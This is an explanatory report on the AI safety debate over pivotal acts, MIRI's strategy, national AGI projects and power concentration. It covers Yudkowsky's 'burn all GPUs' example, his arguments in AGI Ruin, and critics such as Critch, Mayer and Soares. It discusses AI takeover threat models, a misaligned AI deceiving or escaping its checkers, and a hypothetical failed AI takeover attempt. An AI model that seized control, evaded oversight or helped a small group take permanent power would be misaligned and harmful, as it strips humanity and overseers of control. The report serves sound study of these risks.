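# Pivotal acts and national AGI projects: how AI safety researchers came to question their own plans for centralized control

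## Why did people worried about AI want to put it under central control?

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing large-scale harm. Some researchers in the field have proposed, or at least expected, that a small number of people would take charge of the most powerful AI systems, and they thought this would make the world safer. Others came to see that arrangement as a danger in itself.

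Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Superintelligence may come soon after AGI, because AI research is itself intellectual work. An AGI could help design a better AGI, which could design a better one still. Writers call a fast version of this feedback an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, but added that humans have the advantage of making the first move.

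Alignment is the problem of building an AI that reliably does what its developers or operators intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They choose a score, run the system on many examples, and adjust the numbers inside it (the model weights) until the score improves. A good score shows that the system behaved well on those examples, but not what it will do in circumstances unlike them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) built much of his case in *AGI Ruin* on this gap. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for longer than almost anyone. He argued that developers must train a system where its mistakes are harmless, and that its good behaviour must then carry over to situations where a mistake could kill everybody. Engineers normally learn by fixing what fails, but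 the first serious failure here might leave nobody alive to fix it.

### One careless developer is enough

Even if a careful company builds the first AGI and aligns it correctly, other groups will still be working on their own, and they might not be careful. The company can't just wait for them to lose interest. Yudkowsky pointed out that the chips used to train AI are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to do what only the leader could do before. He estimated that five more groups would be able to build AGI within two years of the first, though he did not derive either number. He argued that an agreement among the biggest developers to hold back would only delay the point at which weaker groups could build AGI, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

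Building something weak and safe does not help either. A sponge is very safe, he remarked, but having one does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia from the circle around MIRI, makes the same point with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for catastrophic ones. The other cards are lesser AI systems, such as chess programs or stock-trading software. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some special card stops it. A safe but limited AI is an ordinary card, so drawing it does not stop the dealing.

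An example with invented numbers shows how much this premise matters. Suppose six developers reach AGI (the leader and Yudkowsky's five), each has an independent 90 percent chance of aligning its system, and any single failure is fatal. The chance that all six succeed is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. If the leader were certain to succeed, that chance would rise only to 59 percent, because the other five could still fail. If the leader were the only developer, it would be 90 percent. On these assumptions, reducing the number of developers to one improves the odds far more than perfecting the leader's system.

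The assumptions behind this calculation can be disputed, however. It treats each developer's odds as independent, but a laboratory that found a way to align the strongest systems could share it and improve everyone's odds. It also treats every failure as fatal. If many aligned systems were already running and could detect and contain a misaligned one, the world would survive one developer's carelessness. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely because he believes a sufficiently capable system could build its own means of attack without human infrastructure, faster than people could react. His argument depends on what high intelligence makes possible, which no experiment has settled. People who find it convincing have a strong reason to look for a way to stop more developers from building such systems.

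### Two plans for stopping the next developer

In one plan, a small team is the first to build an aligned AGI and uses it for a pivotal act, a deliberate and decisive action that prevents any other group from building a dangerous AGI. The team might work at a company or a research institute, and it would act while few or no others had an AGI.

Under the other plan, a government gathers all frontier AGI development (work on the most capable current systems) into one organization for the whole country or a bloc of allies. Supporters reason that companies in a race skimp on safety to stay ahead, and that a centralized project with no domestic competitors would have less reason to. Thieves would also have fewer separate security systems to break into, which matters because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.

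Even writers who distrust the second plan accept part of the case for it. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leans against centralizing, but accepts that a single project would probably reduce racing between western companies, though perhaps only slightly. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* is a deliberately one-sided collection of worries about concentrated power, but it acknowledges that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

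A national project would not control developers in other countries. An American project would still have Chinese rivals, so some of the risk from careless developers would remain, and the project would need either an agreement with those rivals or a lead over them. A modest lead could give it time for safety work at the most dangerous stage, and a large lead could let it do much more.

### What a decisive lead would mean

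A lead of that size is called a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of this debate has taken place, defines it as a lead large enough for complete world domination and adds that whether a technology provides one depends on what everyone else has. A kingdom with machine guns and radios could have beaten any army in the year 1000, but the same equipment would give a country no such advantage today.

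The atomic bomb is a harder case. Only the United States had it from 1945 to 1949. The United States could arguably have gone on to rule the world by attacking Soviet cities at once and quickly replacing the few bombs it had. But this might have failed, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and army. Dominating other states takes more than the power to destroy them, because a dominant state may also need to be safe from every counterattack, including those its enemies have yet to invent.

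AGI might turn a short lead into such an advantage. Suppose one project is a year ahead of the next, and its AGIs do ten years' worth of research in that year. By the time the second project builds its first AGI, the leader has technology a decade more advanced. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a point in this kind of intelligence explosion when the first project determines what happens next for the world. It could block rivals by sabotage, persuasion or force. It could also choose to hand power back, for instance by releasing its models to the public or giving the weights to political leaders. Forethought presents this scenario as plausible but speculative, and says its likelihood depends on how fast, large and concentrated the explosion is. If progress is slow or a rival steals the weights, a one-year lead may not grow, or may disappear.

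An advantage of this kind is very useful to a team that wants to stop careless developers, and equally useful to one that wants to rule.

### Disobedient machines and obedient ones

Both plans were meant to prevent AI takeover, in which humans lose control to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Power concentration is a different failure, in which a few people or institutions gain control over AI and what it makes possible. This can happen even if AI systems obey perfectly, in which case the outcome depends on whom they obey.

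The definition of an aligned AI leaves open whose intentions the system carries out, and Yudkowsky deliberately set that question aside. His standard for success was that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", so even a world under a single permanent ruler would count as success. He treated the choice of government as a secondary problem because he expected everybody to die, but it becomes a central one as soon as extinction seems less likely.

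Progress on alignment can increase the danger that someone will use AI to seize power. An AI that might ignore orders or turn on the person giving them is a poor tool for a would-be dictator, and alignment removes that problem. Rulers have also always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse to help. Obedient AI could do much of their work, which could remove this check on tyranny. In the extreme case that Forethought describes, a small group could seize permanent control.

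Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the chance of AI takeover is 60 percent, and that if humans do keep control, there is a 30 percent chance that a few of them seize it permanently. The overall chance of such a seizure is then 12 percent, which is 30 percent of the remaining 40. If better alignment cuts the takeover risk to 20 percent, humans keep control in 80 percent of cases, and the overall chance of a permanent seizure doubles to 24 percent, even though the 30 percent hasn't changed. The combined risk still falls, from 72 percent to 44. But if achieving this alignment required giving a few people control of the only AGI, and that raised the 30 percent to 60, the combined risk would be 68 percent, only slightly below the original 72.

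The answer depends on the starting figures. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 95 percent, and believes that central control would lower it substantially, will accept almost any trade-off of this kind, while someone who puts it at 5 percent will see mostly the drawbacks. The calculation also treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which Yudkowsky, for one, would not, since people under a dictatorship are at least alive. Much of the disagreement over central control is about these quantities, which nobody can measure reliably.

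### From specialist forums to the White House

The question of who should control AGI was once discussed mostly by specialists, but by 2026 the US president was discussing whether the state should own part of the companies trying to build it. On 28 September 2026, TIME journalists asked President Donald Trump whether he would nationalize the leading AI companies, and he said no. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Stan reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Owning shares in AI companies is very different from running a single national project, and the motives are often different too. In *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*, Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary linked the growing calls for profit sharing to fears about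 jobs.

The argument over central control developed roughly as follows:

- 2010s: Yudkowsky and others at MIRI work out the idea of a pivotal act, at first under the name "pivotal event".
- 2021–2022: The dispute becomes public, as the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objects to planning such acts and Yudkowsky insists in *AGI Ruin* that one is necessary.
- 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecasts a government-led AGI project, and others discuss a "Manhattan Project for AI".
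- From December 2024: Forethought and later critics warn that a single project would concentrate power, which Forethought tentatively judges to outweigh the benefits.
- 2026: Nationalization enters ordinary politics, with proposals ranging from Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund holding half the stock of the top AI companies to the journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

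## What is a pivotal act, and why did its advocates think one was necessary?

Arbital defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Few actions could meet this standard, because the effects of most improvements, even large ones, become indistinguishable from those of other events within a few centuries. To matter after a billion years, an action would have to change whether humanity has a future or how good that future can be. AI safety researchers use the term for an event that settles the development of AI in humanity's favour, or makes a good outcome far more likely.

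### A deliberately narrow definition

Yudkowsky wrote the original entry and made "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that its users keep the definition narrow because they expect other people to stretch it. A companion entry, *Guarded definition*, calls such stretching "an unusually strong discourtesy".

The entry illustrates the pressure he expected with the example of a funder who fears human extinction and offers grants for "AI safety". Making something smarter than yourself safe is very hard, and a researcher may never finish. A paper on how robotic cars will put truck drivers out of work is much easier to write. The applicant can still argue that it bears on extinction, because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile to one another, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Every step might be true, but truckers' jobs are one of many influences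 on economic growth, and their effect on human survival is tiny. The narrow definition rules out such arguments.

It also rules out some ideas much closer to MIRI's own work. One is an AI confined so tightly that it can only prove theorems people have chosen in advance. A computer checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Such an AI might be safe, and it would help mathematicians, whose work might in turn help with alignment. But nobody has found a theorem whose proof would save the world, and without one, the AI would not change the contest between AI developers.

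Until late 2021, "pivotal" applied to any event that decided humanity's fate, including one in which AI destroyed everybody. That November, MIRI published a written conversation in which Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher, argued about how hard alignment would be. A reader pointed out that questions such as "how hard is the easiest pivotal act?" have a very different answer if destroying the world counts, since that is much easier than saving it. Yudkowsky agreed to change the terms, and the entry now uses "pivotal act" only for good events and "existential catastrophe" for bad ones.

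People kept stretching the term anyway. In June 2022, a reminder entitled *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Some readers resented it. One suspected that the "researchers" whose usage the entry described were about half a dozen people in MIRI's offices, and thought they had no right to call a usage rude. Another thought a dull phrase such as "gigayear benefit" would have survived better, because "pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist would write.

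Delaying AGI by a few years counts as a pivotal act only if someone has a plan for making the world safe in that time, though people often misuse the term for any such delay. A six-year delay is enough if the plan takes six years, but without a plan the danger returns when the delay ends.

### Which events would count

Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes enhancing human intelligence, provided the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. It also includes several things a limited AI might do. The AI could upload human researchers by scanning their brains in enough detail to run them as computer programs. It could prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, perhaps only for a while and with acceptable collateral damage. Or it could design nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) that led directly to one of the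 other results.

The list of pivotal acts leaves out curing cancer, which would save millions of lives every year but leave developers still racing and alignment still unsolved. It leaves out making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, for the same reason. It also leaves out an expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very clever, because enhancement counts only if it produces people who can solve problems that nobody can solve now.

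A world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technology is a borderline case. Arbital doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that such a government could stop careless developers only while it lasted, and only if it caught all of them. It would not, by itself, give anyone the knowledge to build a safe superintelligence. Gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120 is also borderline.

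The card-deck comparison gives a rough idea of how large an effect an act must have to be pivotal. Cards are dealt until an ace turns up, and each ace is either a good or a catastrophic superintelligence. A card that raised the share of good aces from 10 percent to 90 percent would be pivotal, even though dealing would continue. A card that raised the chance of a good ace from 50 percent to 51 percent would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal", and one that slowed the deal by 1 percent would hardly matter. Arbital does not specify where the threshold lies between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of 80.

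### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The most detailed example is about uploading human minds. Suppose a team has an AI that can design and build nanotechnology but cannot model human minds in any detail, a restriction meant to stop it from manipulating people. The team tells it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as few errors as possible. The AI finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as tests. The team then uploads fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal.

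In one calendar year, each of the fifty uploads would experience 10,000 years, and together they would do 500,000 researcher-years of work. Half a million ordinary researchers could do as much work in a year, but each would have only that year to spend on the problem. An upload could spend a century on an idea in less than four calendar days, discover that it was wrong, and start again.

Even so, uploading them would not by itself save the world, because they would still have to solve alignment and might fail. Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because they would no longer have to hurry to keep up with their rivals and would have almost unlimited time to check their work.

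However, the figure of 500,000 is best read as a measure of thinking time. If the researchers tested an idea by training an AI on an ordinary computer, the computer would not run any faster for them. A training run that took a month would last more than 800 years from their point of view. The advantage would therefore be enormous if alignment is mostly theoretical work, and much smaller if it depends on experiments with large systems.

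Yudkowsky was looking for a limited AI that could still do something pivotal. According to the entry, Google Maps is perfectly safe but, like his sponge, cannot do anything pivotal. The hard question is whether any pivotal task requires so few dangerous abilities that building an AI for it would be much safer than building one that can do everything.

### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI (2017) explained in a fundraising post where such a task would fit in a larger strategy. The institute worked backward from the outcome it wanted, repeatedly asking what would most probably have to happen first, until it reached things people could do at the time.

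MIRI wanted humanity to work out what the best long-run future would be and then bring it about. MIRI thought that anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision would probably make catastrophic mistakes, so humanity would first need a stable period to learn and think. Humanity could not have that stability while AGI threatened to kill everybody within decades. MIRI called this the acute risk period, and concluded that somebody had to end it before anyone tried to settle the long-run future.

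Ending the danger would probably take some new technology, and MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this. The developers would have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks, just enough to end the danger. They would need a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with no more abilities than those tasks required. They would also need a lead over their rivals, to give them time for safety work, and a detailed understanding of what each part of their system was doing. Researchers could prepare for this by steering the field towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align, and MIRI saw this as its own role.

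Some readers took all this for MIRI's plan to build an AGI itself. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected them, explaining that the steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. Other readers misread "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought developers could save effort on safety by keeping the system weak. MIRI meant that developers should work as hard as possible on safety and keep the system's abilities to a minimum, because each added ability is another thing that can go wrong.

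MIRI also listed what a project would need before anyone could rely on it, including strict secrecy about its research, a commitment to the common good and "trustworthy command", which meant that everyone in charge understood how dangerous the work was and that non-technical managers would not object if technical leaders had to delete the code or abandon the project. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its criteria. None of the criteria required outside supervision, so the plan depended heavily on the character and judgment of the people inside the project.

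### What "burn all GPUs" stood for

In the conversation with Ngo on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that in the best case only a very few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years, and that one of them would have to perform a pivotal act within that time.

His usual example was to build tiny self-replicating machines that would spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world. GPUs are the chips that developers use to train most advanced AI. He said at once that he did not intend to do it. The machines would have to find chips in every kind of building and leave everything else alone, which would require far more alignment work than necessary. He had in mind another act that would be easier to align, but it was also outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can publicly propose without seeming extreme. He used the GPU example because it required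 about the right amount of power and was about as unacceptable as the other act.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky described his example as "a mild overestimate" of the power that an act would need. He could truthfully tell anyone outraged by it that he did not advocate it. When Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed changes that would not need such extreme measures, Yudkowsky gave another reason for choosing the example. He had wanted "to be frank about these things being scary", since a vague proposal can easily sound less frightening than it is.

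Readers disagreed about whether this helped. One asked why anyone who objected to an act of war would feel better on learning that the real plan was just as extreme. Another was reassured, because it made clear that the discussion was theoretical. But as long as the preferred act remained secret, nobody else could examine its side effects or check whether it really was easier to align. Many people came to think of a pivotal act as using AGI to take over the world. Mayer (2023) called this a misunderstanding in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*. How much of a misunderstanding it is depends on what carrying out such an act would involve.

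### Why nothing weak would be enough

A safer plan would use a weak AI to do something just strong enough to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that no such "pivotal weak act" exists. His argument runs as follows:

1. Soon after the first AGI, several other groups will be able to build one, and at least one of them will build a system that kills everybody.
2. To prevent this, someone who has AGI early must do something that stops all the others.
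3. People cannot do this without AGI. If they could, they could do it today. The developers they would have to stop don't want to stop, and are about as capable as they are.
4. The act therefore needs an AI that can do things its operators could not have worked out for themselves.
5. An AI that capable is dangerous unless its developers have aligned it.
6. So no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to perform a pivotal act.

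The fifth premise rests on Yudkowsky's claim that the abilities an AI needs to plan the removal of the world's GPUs would also let it plan many other things, some of them lethal. By analogy, he argued that nobody can build a system that is good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because the skills are the same. A developer might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He compared an AI that could plan the removal of GPUs to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable.

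Nor could its developers practise the act itself. Nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, he remarked, because people will notice.

He was scornful of milder ideas. He thought that having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate, for example, would be "cool" but would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI. A later edition of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website mostly replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use", but the argument is the same.

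In 2021, Ngo had already suggested a milder task for an AI, which was to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. The AI would only be solving intellectual problems, and Ngo thought a system might understand the world much better than people do without pursuing its own goals. Humans evolved by struggling to survive, whereas developers could train an AI mostly on answering questions. He saw GPT-3, an early language model, as some evidence for this view because it could reason about a range of subjects while showing little sign of pursuing goals.

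Yudkowsky replied that this task would be more dangerous than engineering nanotechnology, because an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He added that calling the work intellectual would not make it safer, since every answer that people act on affects the world. He conceded that if proving a single difficult theorem would somehow save the world, a shallow system with an enormous memory for patterns of proof might manage it safely. But he didn't believe that alignment research was anything like that.

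Another critic proposed confining a system with roughly the ability of ten Terence Taos (Tao is a leading mathematician) and having it spend the equivalent of twenty years writing a textbook on alignment, which human experts would then check. This assumes that there is a range of ability in which an AI can do useful alignment research but cannot yet escape or deceive the people checking its work. If that range is wide, Yudkowsky's conclusion is wrong, because an AI too weak to do much harm could supply the knowledge that makes stronger ones safe. If it is very narrow, developers might pass through it before they could make much use of it. Ngo and Yudkowsky did not settle how wide the range is, and driving and GPT-3 are too different from this case to settle the question.

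The third premise is also weaker than it looks. Some things are impossible only because the people with the power to do them are unwilling. Governments can find large data centres and chip factories, and if enough of them agreed, they could close these sites without AGI. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected the acts he knew of to remain politically unthinkable, but that political forecast could be wrong.

MIRI itself soon became more hopeful about governments. In 2023, after public discussion of extinction risk had grown and improved, it began working towards an international agreement to halt progress on AI smarter than humans. According to a later MIRI footnote, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They thought people should first enhance human minds, for instance by uploading, and leave the problem to the smarter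 people who resulted. Uploading and enhancement were both on Arbital's list of pivotal acts, but an agreement among governments, rather than the first AGI, would now provide the time to develop them.

### Does the concept mislead?

Some critics would rather drop the term than defend its definition, because they think the concept distorts how people look for solutions. Critch makes a separate argument in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), that planning such an act is harmful in itself.

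One critic on LessWrong argued that the concept of a pivotal act divides actions into pivotal ones and all the rest, when they actually vary by degrees, and that it encourages people to imagine heroic deeds. Complex systems seldom become safe that way. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but engineers make nuclear power stations safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to another. The critic also asked readers to name a pivotal act from the last three billion years, and suspected that replacing a large, vague problem with a neat one had made the original problem harder to solve.

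The same habit of thought appears in the argument against weak pivotal acts, which treats AI systems as either strong enough to perform a pivotal act or too weak to matter. On this view, a safety technique that works only on today's systems seems worthless, even if researchers could extend it a little with each new generation. The critic also expected ordinary incentives to help, since companies may find that aligned systems sell better.

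A defender of the concept replied that general lessons about complex systems tell us little about AGI, which has no close precedent. He argued that if everybody dies by default, somebody has to do something to change that, and he saw no smooth path from the world of 2022 to a good future without deliberate, major actions. He added that concrete plans look harder than vague ones because people can see their flaws. The critic agreed that present trends led to catastrophe but thought a gradual change of course could still avoid it, without any single event that people would recognize as decisive at the time.

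A hypothetical example shows what each side has right. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity every year. The chance of surviving thirty years is then about one in 800. Suppose people then adopt twenty separate safety measures, none of them pivotal, and each cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The yearly risk falls to about 2.4 percent, and the chance of surviving thirty years rises to about 48 percent. Small improvements also add up in Arbital's own figures, where eighty improvements of one percentage point would raise the share of good aces from 10 percent to 90, just as a single pivotal card would.

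But a risk of 2.4 percent a year, sustained for a century, would leave humanity less than a one in ten chance of survival. Another participant in the dispute thought this was the part of the concept worth keeping. People who prefer many small steps need not name one decisive act, but they should be able to explain how their steps would eventually end the acute risk period.

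## Does a pivotal act amount to seizing control of the world?

People who call a pivotal act a takeover and people who deny it are often looking at different features of the same act. When the World Health Organization led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, the result was worldwide and permanent, yet hardly anyone would say that the organization had seized control of the world. It worked with national governments, and its power extended only to a virus. A colonel who overthrows his government and suspends the constitution has seized control in the plainest sense, even though his power stops at the border. Five questions separate the features that matter:

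1. Does the act coerce people who have not consented to it?
2. Does it reach the whole world?
3. Does it last?
4. Does it cover one technology, or government in general?
5. Can anyone hold the actor to account, by overruling or removing it?

The colonel's coup fits the idea of a seizure on every count except reach. The smallpox campaign fits it only on reach and duration.

The table gives answers for four candidates: Yudkowsky's GPU example in its simplest form, and three adapted from Arbital's lists. The answers are this report's own, and they assume that a small team acts without government backing, that the uploaded and enhanced people are volunteers, and that the attack on hardware happens only once.

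| Candidate | Coerces? | Worldwide? | Lasts? | One technology or general? | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying rivals' hardware | Yes | Yes | No, only until the owners rebuild | One technology, though much else depends on the same chips | Possibly, since governments could arrest the team afterwards |
| Uploading researchers | No | No | Yes, while the computers run | Neither, at first | Barely, because the uploads think much faster than any overseer |
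| Enhancing human intelligence | No | Only if the treatment spreads | Yes | Neither | Yes, at least at first |
| Permanent monitoring regime | Yes | Yes | Yes | One technology on paper, perhaps all computing in practice | Not if a small team runs it |

Only the monitoring regime comes close to seizing control of the world on all five tests. Enhancement is furthest from it, because the enhanced people would still live among everyone else under the same laws.

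Uploading is harder to judge. Copying volunteers into a computer coerces nobody and is not itself a seizure of power, but it would give someone the means to carry one out. If fifty uploads ran 10,000 times faster than normal, an overseer who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for 27 years of their time between visits. Mayer imagined uploading himself at a million times normal speed, with the ability to copy himself and edit his own mind. He thought he could then probably either solve alignment or gain enough control to deal with every existential risk directly. He later added that there were fewer than ten people he would feel really confident about uploading.

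The table also leaves out the risk of an act going wrong. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He was explaining how far researchers were from building anything even that safe, and for someone who expects everybody to die, those odds are a great improvement. But most people who would bear the risk do not share his expectation, and nobody would have asked them. Under a stricter test of consent, any act with odds like these would fail, even uploading willing volunteers.

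### A single strike only buys time

Destroying hardware looks milder in the table than its reputation suggests because the effect wears off. That also makes it a poor pivotal act. When someone suggested launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth, Yudkowsky said even that wouldn't be pivotal. He said that a generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved enough for the old machines to run an AGI. The other person answered that if AGI were between six months and two years away, a ten-year delay would multiply the time for solving alignment by five to twenty.

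Readers of Mayer's post had a similar exchange. One liked the idea of an AI that melts all the GPUs and then shuts itself down, since an AI with a single limited task should be easier to build. Another replied that people would just make more GPUs, so the system would have to keep melting them until the world reached some better situation. Meanwhile, somebody would have to deal with the owners who wanted their computers back, which the second reader thought could be done either by winning the support of the world's governments or by making the system very hard to stop.

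Yudkowsky would count as a pivotal act a version in which his tiny machines remained after melting the GPUs and prevented anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, until someone lifted the restriction. Critics pointed out ways people might get around this. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work. Chip designers could learn which features the machines looked for and disguise new AI chips as permitted ones. Developers could also spread a training run over thousands of home computers. A defender answered that a team with such machines could respond with further moves. That is surely right, but each move would mean watching or destroying more things.

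Prevention also has to be nearly perfect. By one estimate, Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed about a tenth of the country's centrifuges. That may be a success if the aim is delay, but a single surviving AGI project could be fatal. As an invented example, suppose twenty groups a year try to build a forbidden AGI, and a monitoring system has a 99 percent chance of catching each one. Its chance of catching all of them for ten years is only about 13 percent. Raising that to 82 percent would require a 99.9 percent chance of catching each group. This is why people who started by watching a few large data centres might end up wanting to watch nearly everything.

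The main argument for "yes" is that lasting prevention of dangerous AI requires surveillance and enforcement, and whoever runs them has a standing veto over everyone else. The veto may officially cover only dangerous AI, but the people who hold it also decide what counts as dangerous. Hospitals, banks and armies all depend on computers, so anyone who can forbid the use of a computer has power over all of them. Yudkowsky used the same argument against someone else's proposal when he asked Critch about the "global dictatorship" that would have to monitor every computer.

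The argument is strong, but it also applies to regulation and treaties. Mayer accepted that nobody can prevent misaligned AGI without a great deal of control over the world, and complained that people who prefer regulation talk as though it could work without such control. A treaty would need enforcement too. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* favours a moratorium that would begin as an agreement between the United States and China and grow into a global one. The essay considers enforcement possible because training takes enormous computing resources, but says it would take years and need help from other countries. It treats nuclear reprisals as a last resort against countries that refuse to comply.

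Such a treaty would therefore resemble a small team's regime in its reach, its duration and, to some extent, its use of force, but it would differ on consent and accountability. One critic of pivotal acts said that there are two ways to stop people from building AGI: either most people agree on a rule and enforce it on the rest, or a minority with overwhelming power imposes it on everyone. He thought "pivotal act" was a nice name for the second, and that one the whole world agreed to would simply be regulation. A defender answered that rules strict enough to stop people from training AI across ordinary home computers would also be quite authoritarian, and the critic agreed.

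The enforcement argument therefore shows that someone must have a lot of control over AI for as long as the danger lasts, but not that a small team should have it. A limited body might be able to exercise that control under law. But a team that acted alone, and meant its act to last, would have taken that control for itself.

### The power to stop AI could do much more

A separate argument is about what the team could do, whatever it intends. Yudkowsky conceded that if an AI could build machines that safely found and melted GPU farms across the whole planet, it would probably not be much harder to have those machines melt other things, or to show that they could.

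The team might need that threat to survive. Someone asked Yudkowsky whether the nearest government would simply arrest the people responsible, seize their AGI and use it for something else. He admitted he did not know how to solve this problem, but thought it looked much less impossible than alignment. He could more easily imagine Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. His questioner doubted that a small country's protection would be enough, because Singapore would have helped destroy a huge amount of other people's property and major governments would be very tempted to take the AGI. Someone else suggested that Singapore would be a less attractive target if its ally could find and melt any object it chose.

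That last suggestion may be sound strategy, but it means a tool for destroying GPUs would also have to defend the team against every army in the world. A team with such a defence would have something very close to a decisive strategic advantage, even if it only wanted to be left alone.

Defenders of pivotal acts could reply that they want a limited AI that can do only one job, but this is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts. He argues that an AI able to perform a pivotal act would need very general abilities. If he is right, whoever controls that AI could probably also use it to dominate other people. If a much narrower AI could do the job, the danger of domination would be smaller, but there would also be less reason to reject safer plans as too weak.

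A team with the power to rule might not use it. Uploading also leaves more room for limits than the GPU example does, because an AI could stop once it had built the scanning device. But other people would have to judge the team by its promises, and a team that intended to conquer the world would make the same promises.

### Can there be control without a controller?

Mayer denied that a pivotal act has to put one body in charge. He pointed out that the definition doesn't specify a method. If eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would stop anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI, that would be a pivotal act. He would also count a plan of many small actions over a long time, provided it was very likely to save the world.

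His main example was an article so easy to understand, and so widely spread, that its readers would understand alignment well enough to make building a misaligned AGI by accident practically impossible. The author would need only an internet connection. There would be no central authority afterwards, because control would be spread across all the readers' minds.

This counters the claim that every pivotal act must create a ruler. On the five tests it looks like the smallpox campaign, with even less coercion. But it works only if nobody wants to build a misaligned AGI on purpose, as Mayer acknowledged in reply to a reader. The article would also have to reach everyone able to build an AGI, including people who had not yet entered the field, and they would have to act on it despite commercial pressure. Nobody knows how to write such an article, or whether the knowledge it would contain exists.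 Mayer also said that all the pivotal acts he knew of would eventually produce some powerful controlling structure, even if it was spread out.

A reader suggested another way to change many minds at once. An AI might try to take over the world and narrowly fail, killing thousands or millions of people, and frightened governments might then ban further development and enforce the ban militarily. The reader stressed that he was not recommending this. Mayer put the chance of that outcome at probably less than 10 percent, because governments that had seen an AI come so close to taking over might well decide to build their own, believing they could do it better.

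Some pivotal acts might therefore not involve seizing power at all. But the examples that most clearly avoid it also depend most on other people choosing to cooperate, and the argument for pivotal acts began from the fear that some people would not.

### Giving the future back

Nate Soares of MIRI offered a different defence. He agreed that a small group must not directly decide humanity's future, but thought such a group might still have to act. Ideally, he said, a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of AGI, but he did not think that was achievable and had little faith in decisions by committee. He supported more modest efforts at coordination, but expected the job to fall to whoever was in a position to do it.

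As in MIRI's 2017 strategy, the group would postpone the larger questions until the danger was over. It would then hand them to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morality permanent 2,000 years ago. Any company, government or nation that made its values permanent today would be making a similar mistake.

Soares was fairly optimistic that a successful group would do as he hoped. He thought that once the world was no longer in immediate danger of destruction, there would be time to study the options before making any lasting decision. A group able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and he expected such people to see why they should not make their own opinions permanent. He said the serious alignment researchers he knew were already trying to work out how to avoid doing so, and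 often said that it should not matter who did the job if it was done properly.

Soares's first reason is about what a group could do, and the others are about what kind of people would be in it. He gave little evidence that people skilled at aligning an AI would also be willing to give up power. The researchers he described had never held this kind of power, and they might lose control of the project to executives or officials who had never taken part in those discussions.

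Another critic objected that no neutral process exists. Moral theories mostly agree about ordinary cases but diverge beyond them, so whoever picks the process is choosing between those theories for everyone. A defender replied that Soares wanted the people running the AGI not to favour their own values over everybody else's, and wasn't asking for a process free of human values. The defender thought people would probably come to agree about large questions such as slavery, and could lead different lives where their tastes differed.

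This reply makes the goal clearer, but someone would still have to decide whose wishes the process counts and when it begins. Until then, the same small group would remain in charge.

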